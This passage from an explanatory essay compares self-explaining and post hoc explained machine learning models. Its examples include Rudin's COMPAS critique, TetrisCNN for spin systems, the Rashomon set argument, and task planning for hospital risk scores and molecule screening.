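These constraints make no sense for a chest X-ray, since the risk of disease shouldn't rise with the brightness of one pixel. Experts usually explain an image by pointing to parts of it, so Rudin favours prototype networks like the ones for birds. For X-rays, it would also be sensible to require that the evidence come from the patient's body. Rudin cites a network that used the word "portable" on the image, which identifies the type of X-ray machine. The requirement would exclude that word, but not patterns too faint for people to see, such as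 the compression artefacts that misled the bird networks.

Physicists need something different again for a spin system, a grid of atoms that each point up (+1) or down (−1) when measured. As experimenters change the conditions, the atoms can go from a disordered arrangement to an ordered one. The task is to detect this change and find out which pattern of spins distinguishes the two sides. Physicists describe such patterns with spin correlators, which are averages of products of spins. For neighbours in a row of D atoms, the correlator is

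C = (S₁S₂ + S₂S₃ + … + S_{D−1}S_D) / (D − 1)

If six atoms alternate between up and down, all five products are −1, so C is −1. The average spin is zero. A long row of random spins also has an average of about zero, but its C is close to zero rather than −1, so the correlator reveals the alternating order and the average spin doesn't.

*TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026) presented a network whose output depends on such correlators. It has several parallel branches, each processing one small shape of neighbouring sites. A penalty during training switches off the branches that the task doesn't require, and the researchers then write the remaining ones as a formula in correlators. They applied the network to measurements from two real experiments, on grids of 8 × 8 and 6 × 7 atoms. *Speak so a physicist can understand you!* (Cybiński,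 Enouen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier version, which also handled a simulated system with a more complex kind of order.

Building the explanation into the network made sense because experimental data are noisy, and noise can disturb a post hoc explanation even more than it disturbs the prediction. But the design in the 2026 study depends on other methods to first estimate where the change occurs. The network then learns to tell the two sides apart, so a wrong estimate would give it the wrong task. The branches also cover only local shapes, so the network would probably miss order that shows up only across the whole grid.

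Rudin's definition is broader than the one used here. It includes a large network that always predicts more risk for more missed payments, because the network obeys a domain constraint, even though nobody can follow its calculation. Rudin describes a spectrum from lightly constrained models like this to fully transparent ones. This matters for the debate about accuracy because it is much easier to find an accurate model that is interpretable in some respect than one that an expert can follow from inputs to output.

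### Whether self-explaining models are less accurate

Murdoch and colleagues advise using a self-explaining model whenever it is reasonably accurate and relevant, and otherwise training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. They expect to need an opaque model mainly for complex data such as images. In a heading, they call the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy "common", but in the text they write only that practitioners "sometimes" face it. Later they write that self-explaining models fail to reach reasonable predictive accuracy "in many instances".

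Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off, and uses COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, as the main example. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules, produced this model from data on Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
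3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, its rates of true and false positives were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Having that many inputs makes data entry errors more likely. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake.

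This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about the trade-off. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque because the company keeps it secret. Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it, so the comparison doesn't test a simple model against a complicated one that learned from data. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well. But the methods might do equally well because nobody can predict arrests very accurately from the available records, in which case the result may not carry over to tasks where the data allow better predictions.

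Rudin's experience with New York's electrical grid suggests that using a readable model can improve accuracy. Her team predicted failures from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when the team read a model, found errors in the data or in their assumptions, fixed them and trained again. The most accurate models they found were sparse and used meaningful features.

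In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches on that data.

Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce a comparison on three other tabular datasets, with scores given as AUC. XGBoost, like a random forest, is an opaque method that combines many decision trees.

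| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | Explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The explainable boosting machine, an additive model, matches or beats the best opaque method on all three datasets. These figures come from the machine's software documentation, so its developers had an interest in the result. Rudin complains that researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. That may have happened here, since XGBoost did worse than plain logistic regression on heart disease. When Liyanage and Thayasivam retrained the boosting machine on that dataset, it scored 0.887, which would put it slightly behind logistic regression and random forests, though the differences are within the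 reported uncertainty.

The fraud data also show that an accurate additive model isn't always self-explaining. The transaction features are anonymised, so an investigator can see that one of them raised the score but can't tell what the customer did.

For images, the choice depends largely on whether people can name enough of the features that matter for the prediction. Strict concept bottlenecks were as accurate as an ordinary network on a bird dataset, but far less accurate on a dataset with too few concepts to distinguish its classes. Rudin reports that prototype networks are roughly as accurate as the networks they were built from, but most of a prototype network is still opaque.

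Results for molecules vary with the property. For solubility, the errors reported for a three-term equation overlap with those of recent learned models. Nobody has an equally short formula for binding strength, which depends on how a molecule fits a particular protein. For text, Steerling-8B scored about 10% below other models of its size, but it had less training, which probably explains some of the gap.

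The evidence supports Rudin for tables with meaningful features, where self-explaining models often lose almost no accuracy. For images, text and many properties of molecules, a network usually has to learn the useful features itself. Such a model can be accurate with a readable last step, but there is much less evidence that it can be accurate and readable throughout.

### The argument from many equally good models

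Rudin also has a general argument for expecting accurate and readable models to exist, which her paper with Semenova and Parr develops more formally. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set is all the models whose accuracy is within some small margin of the best. If the set is large and its members make varied predictions, a simpler model can probably approximate some of them well, so a simple and accurate model probably exists even if no one has found it.

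Suppose a lender records four yes-or-no facts about each applicant, namely whether they have a job, savings, a home of their own and an existing loan. That gives 16 kinds of applicant, which we assume are equally common. A model predicts for each kind whether its members will repay. If the eight kinds with an existing loan repay exactly half the time, any prediction about them is right half the time, so 2⁸ = 256 different models tie for the highest possible accuracy.

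Whether one of the 256 tied models is simple depends on the other eight kinds of applicants. If those applicants repay exactly when they have a job, one of the tied models is "predict repayment for anyone with a job". If they repay exactly when one or all three of the remaining facts are true, no rule based on a single fact is among the 256. The number of tied models is the same in both cases. Uncertainty about the outcome allows for a simple model but doesn't guarantee one, so the word "probably" is important in Rudin's argument.

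Rudin's argument is a reason to look for a simple model, but Rudin only suspects that large sets of good models are common in practice. One sign of a large set is that very different algorithms score about the same on the data. Finding the simple model can also be a hard computational problem. CORELS needed less than a minute for the Broward County data, but other searches can take far longer, and many organisations have no staff trained to do them.

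Models judged "equally good" have been compared only on the available data. Montavon and colleagues describe two image classifiers with similar accuracy at recognising horses. One used the horse's outline, and the other relied mostly on a copyright tag that appears on many of the horse pictures. Without the tags, the second would do much worse. This strengthens the practical case for a readable model, since someone reading the two models may notice a difference that their scores don't show.

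Having many good models makes it harder to learn about the world from any one of them. A small change in the data can make an algorithm produce a different model with a different explanation. Rudin regards having several good models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues hold that people shouldn't interpret parts of a model that change under small, reasonable changes to the data. Cybiński and colleagues, who want to discover what drives a physical transition, also see such changes as a threat to their conclusions.

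Either route can be right, depending on the task. A court that needs to predict arrests can use any accurate rule that people can check, but a physicist who wants to know which spin pattern marks a transition can't just pick the one that looks most sensible.

### Specifying the task and planning what to do with an explanation

Gambhir and colleagues recommend two steps before anyone chooses a model or an explanation method. The first is to specify the task, which means more than naming the quantity to predict. A modeller should settle:

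- which later question or decision the prediction serves
- which properties the model needs, such as reliable uncertainties or good behaviour on new kinds of data
- how far people must be able to follow the model and connect it with existing knowledge
- which assumptions come with the choice of model type

The main example comes from particle colliders. Physicists train classifiers to label jets, which are sprays of particles, and often compete for the highest classification accuracy. But labelling is usually a step towards measuring some physical quantity, and much of the gain in accuracy disappears in the final measurement. A team that looked only at the classifier's score might reject a readable model for a more accurate one that hardly improves the measurement.

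The second step is an intervention plan, which states in advance what people will do with the explanation. For example, a team planning to compute Shapley values for a jet classifier should first ask whether any value would lead them to change the classifier, trust it less or discard it. Gambhir and colleagues question whether the team needs an explanation if no value could change a decision.

Writing the plan down first also guards against confirmation bias. An explanation that highlights the expected features shows that the model matches expectations, but not that it is correct. If the explanation highlights something unexpected, people can call it a bug or a discovery, whichever they prefer. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a physicist in Newton's position who runs symbolic regression on gravitational data and gets the usual formula plus a small extra term, α/r³. The term could mean that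 the search allows needless complexity, that the model is untrustworthy or that Newton's theory is incomplete. The physicist should decide beforehand what evidence would distinguish these possibilities, much as experimenters often fix their analysis before they look at the result.

Some tasks don't require a calculation that people can follow closely. Gambhir and colleagues give three cases:

- The true relationship is so complicated that no simple formula could express it.
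- The model is a fast surrogate for a calculation that scientists already understand.
- The only aim is a high score on a benchmark.

Gambhir and colleagues don't think anyone doing science can completely ignore a model's structure. A surrogate, such as a learned force field, still needs tests in extreme conditions. Someone who cares only about the error on a fixed data set could use a look-up table, which reproduces every known answer but can't predict a new one.

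On one view, interpretability is a modelling choice and not an inherent property of certain models. Using a post hoc method is then also part of the design if the modeller plans for it from the start. This is a useful way to think about a project because people have to say what they need before they pick a method. But the two routes still aren't equivalent, because a LIME explanation is an approximation even when it is planned.

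### A hospital risk score

Suppose a hospital wants a score to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients can go home. The hospital can't tell from its own records how those patients would do at home, as the asthma error showed. Developers who specify the task will see this problem before they train a model, but neither a self-explaining model nor a post hoc method removes it.

The inputs are a few dozen measurements with medical meanings, and on such data a self-explaining model tends to lose little accuracy. Doctors also know things that aren't in the records. Rudin notes that COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and many may not realise this. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a patient lives alone has to know whether the score already takes that into account, and can see this immediately if the model is a readable list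 of terms.

A good form for this task is a scoring system, in which each feature adds or subtracts a whole number of points. Doctors have used such systems for decades, usually built by hand. RiskSLIM, an algorithm from Rudin's group, chooses the points by minimising

average prediction error + λ × number of features used

where every feature's points must be a whole number, for example between −10 and 10. This is much harder than fitting ordinary weights and rounding them, but rounding can ruin a model. Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.4 would become 0, 0 and 1, and two of the three features would disappear.

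Before seeing the model for the intervention plan, doctors could list the conditions they expect to raise the risk. If a term then has the opposite sign, the team would look at how the hospital treats those patients, and remove or correct the term if treatment explains it. This wouldn't catch every error, but it would make it harder to invent a reason for a strange term afterward.

If the score uses chest X-rays, an opaque network may be needed to analyze them. The network could output named findings, and a radiologist could confirm these before they count toward the score. Murdoch and colleagues note that combining the two routes is sometimes ideal.

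### Screening a million molecules

A chemist with a million candidate molecules and money to test 100 of them has a different task. Simulation takes hours per molecule, which is too slow. Boltz-2 takes one minute per molecule, so it would need about 694 days on a single machine. The small networks in STORM take 18 millionths of a second per molecule and would finish in 18 seconds.

Success depends on how many of the 100 chosen molecules bind to the protein. If one molecule in 1,000 binds, a random choice of 100 will contain 0.1 binders on average. A model whose top 100 contains binders at 100 times that rate will find about ten. The laboratory tests all 100 anyway, so an explanation for each molecule would change very little, and nobody could read a million of them. An opaque model is therefore a reasonable choice for this task.

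To decide whether to trust the ranking for this particular protein, the chemist can compare it with the ranking from a model that receives no information about the protein. If the two are nearly the same, the chemist shouldn't rely on the first model to find molecules that suit this protein in particular. Attribution scores might also show that most of the top 100 molecules rank highly because of the same fragment. The chemist could decide in advance to allow at most 20 molecules with any one fragment, so that a single error in the model can't spoil the whole batch.

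Laboratory tests reveal the model's mistakes only among the molecules that the chemist selects. If the model ranks a good molecule 500,000th, the chemist never tests it. Boltz-2 made this kind of mistake with the extended 15-PGDH compounds. Using a few of the 100 tests on lower-ranked molecules would give some idea of how often this happens, but if binders are very rare, those few tests will probably find none.

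### Explaining why one drug binds

In the third task, the laboratory has already measured that a drug binds, so nobody needs a prediction. The chemist wants to know why, perhaps to make the drug enter the protein's pocket faster. A learned model's accuracy on thousands of other compounds helps little with this. Attribution scores could show which atoms affect the model's output, but the model may have learned from similar drugs rather than from how this one fits the protein.

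For this task, a physics simulation is the best available tool, even though nobody can follow all its steps. The chemist can change a suspected cause and see whether the result changes, and days of computing are practical for a single drug. Learned models can still help by suggesting a starting structure or computing the forces faster.

The plan should state what each test could rule out. Freezing the pocket of Src, for example, could rule out the pocket's movement as the cause of the barrier. A chemist who thinks that a certain amino acid slows the drug's binding can plan a similar laboratory test and predict that replacing the amino acid will speed up binding. If the measured speed doesn't change, the chemist should doubt the explanation, even if it fits the simulation well.
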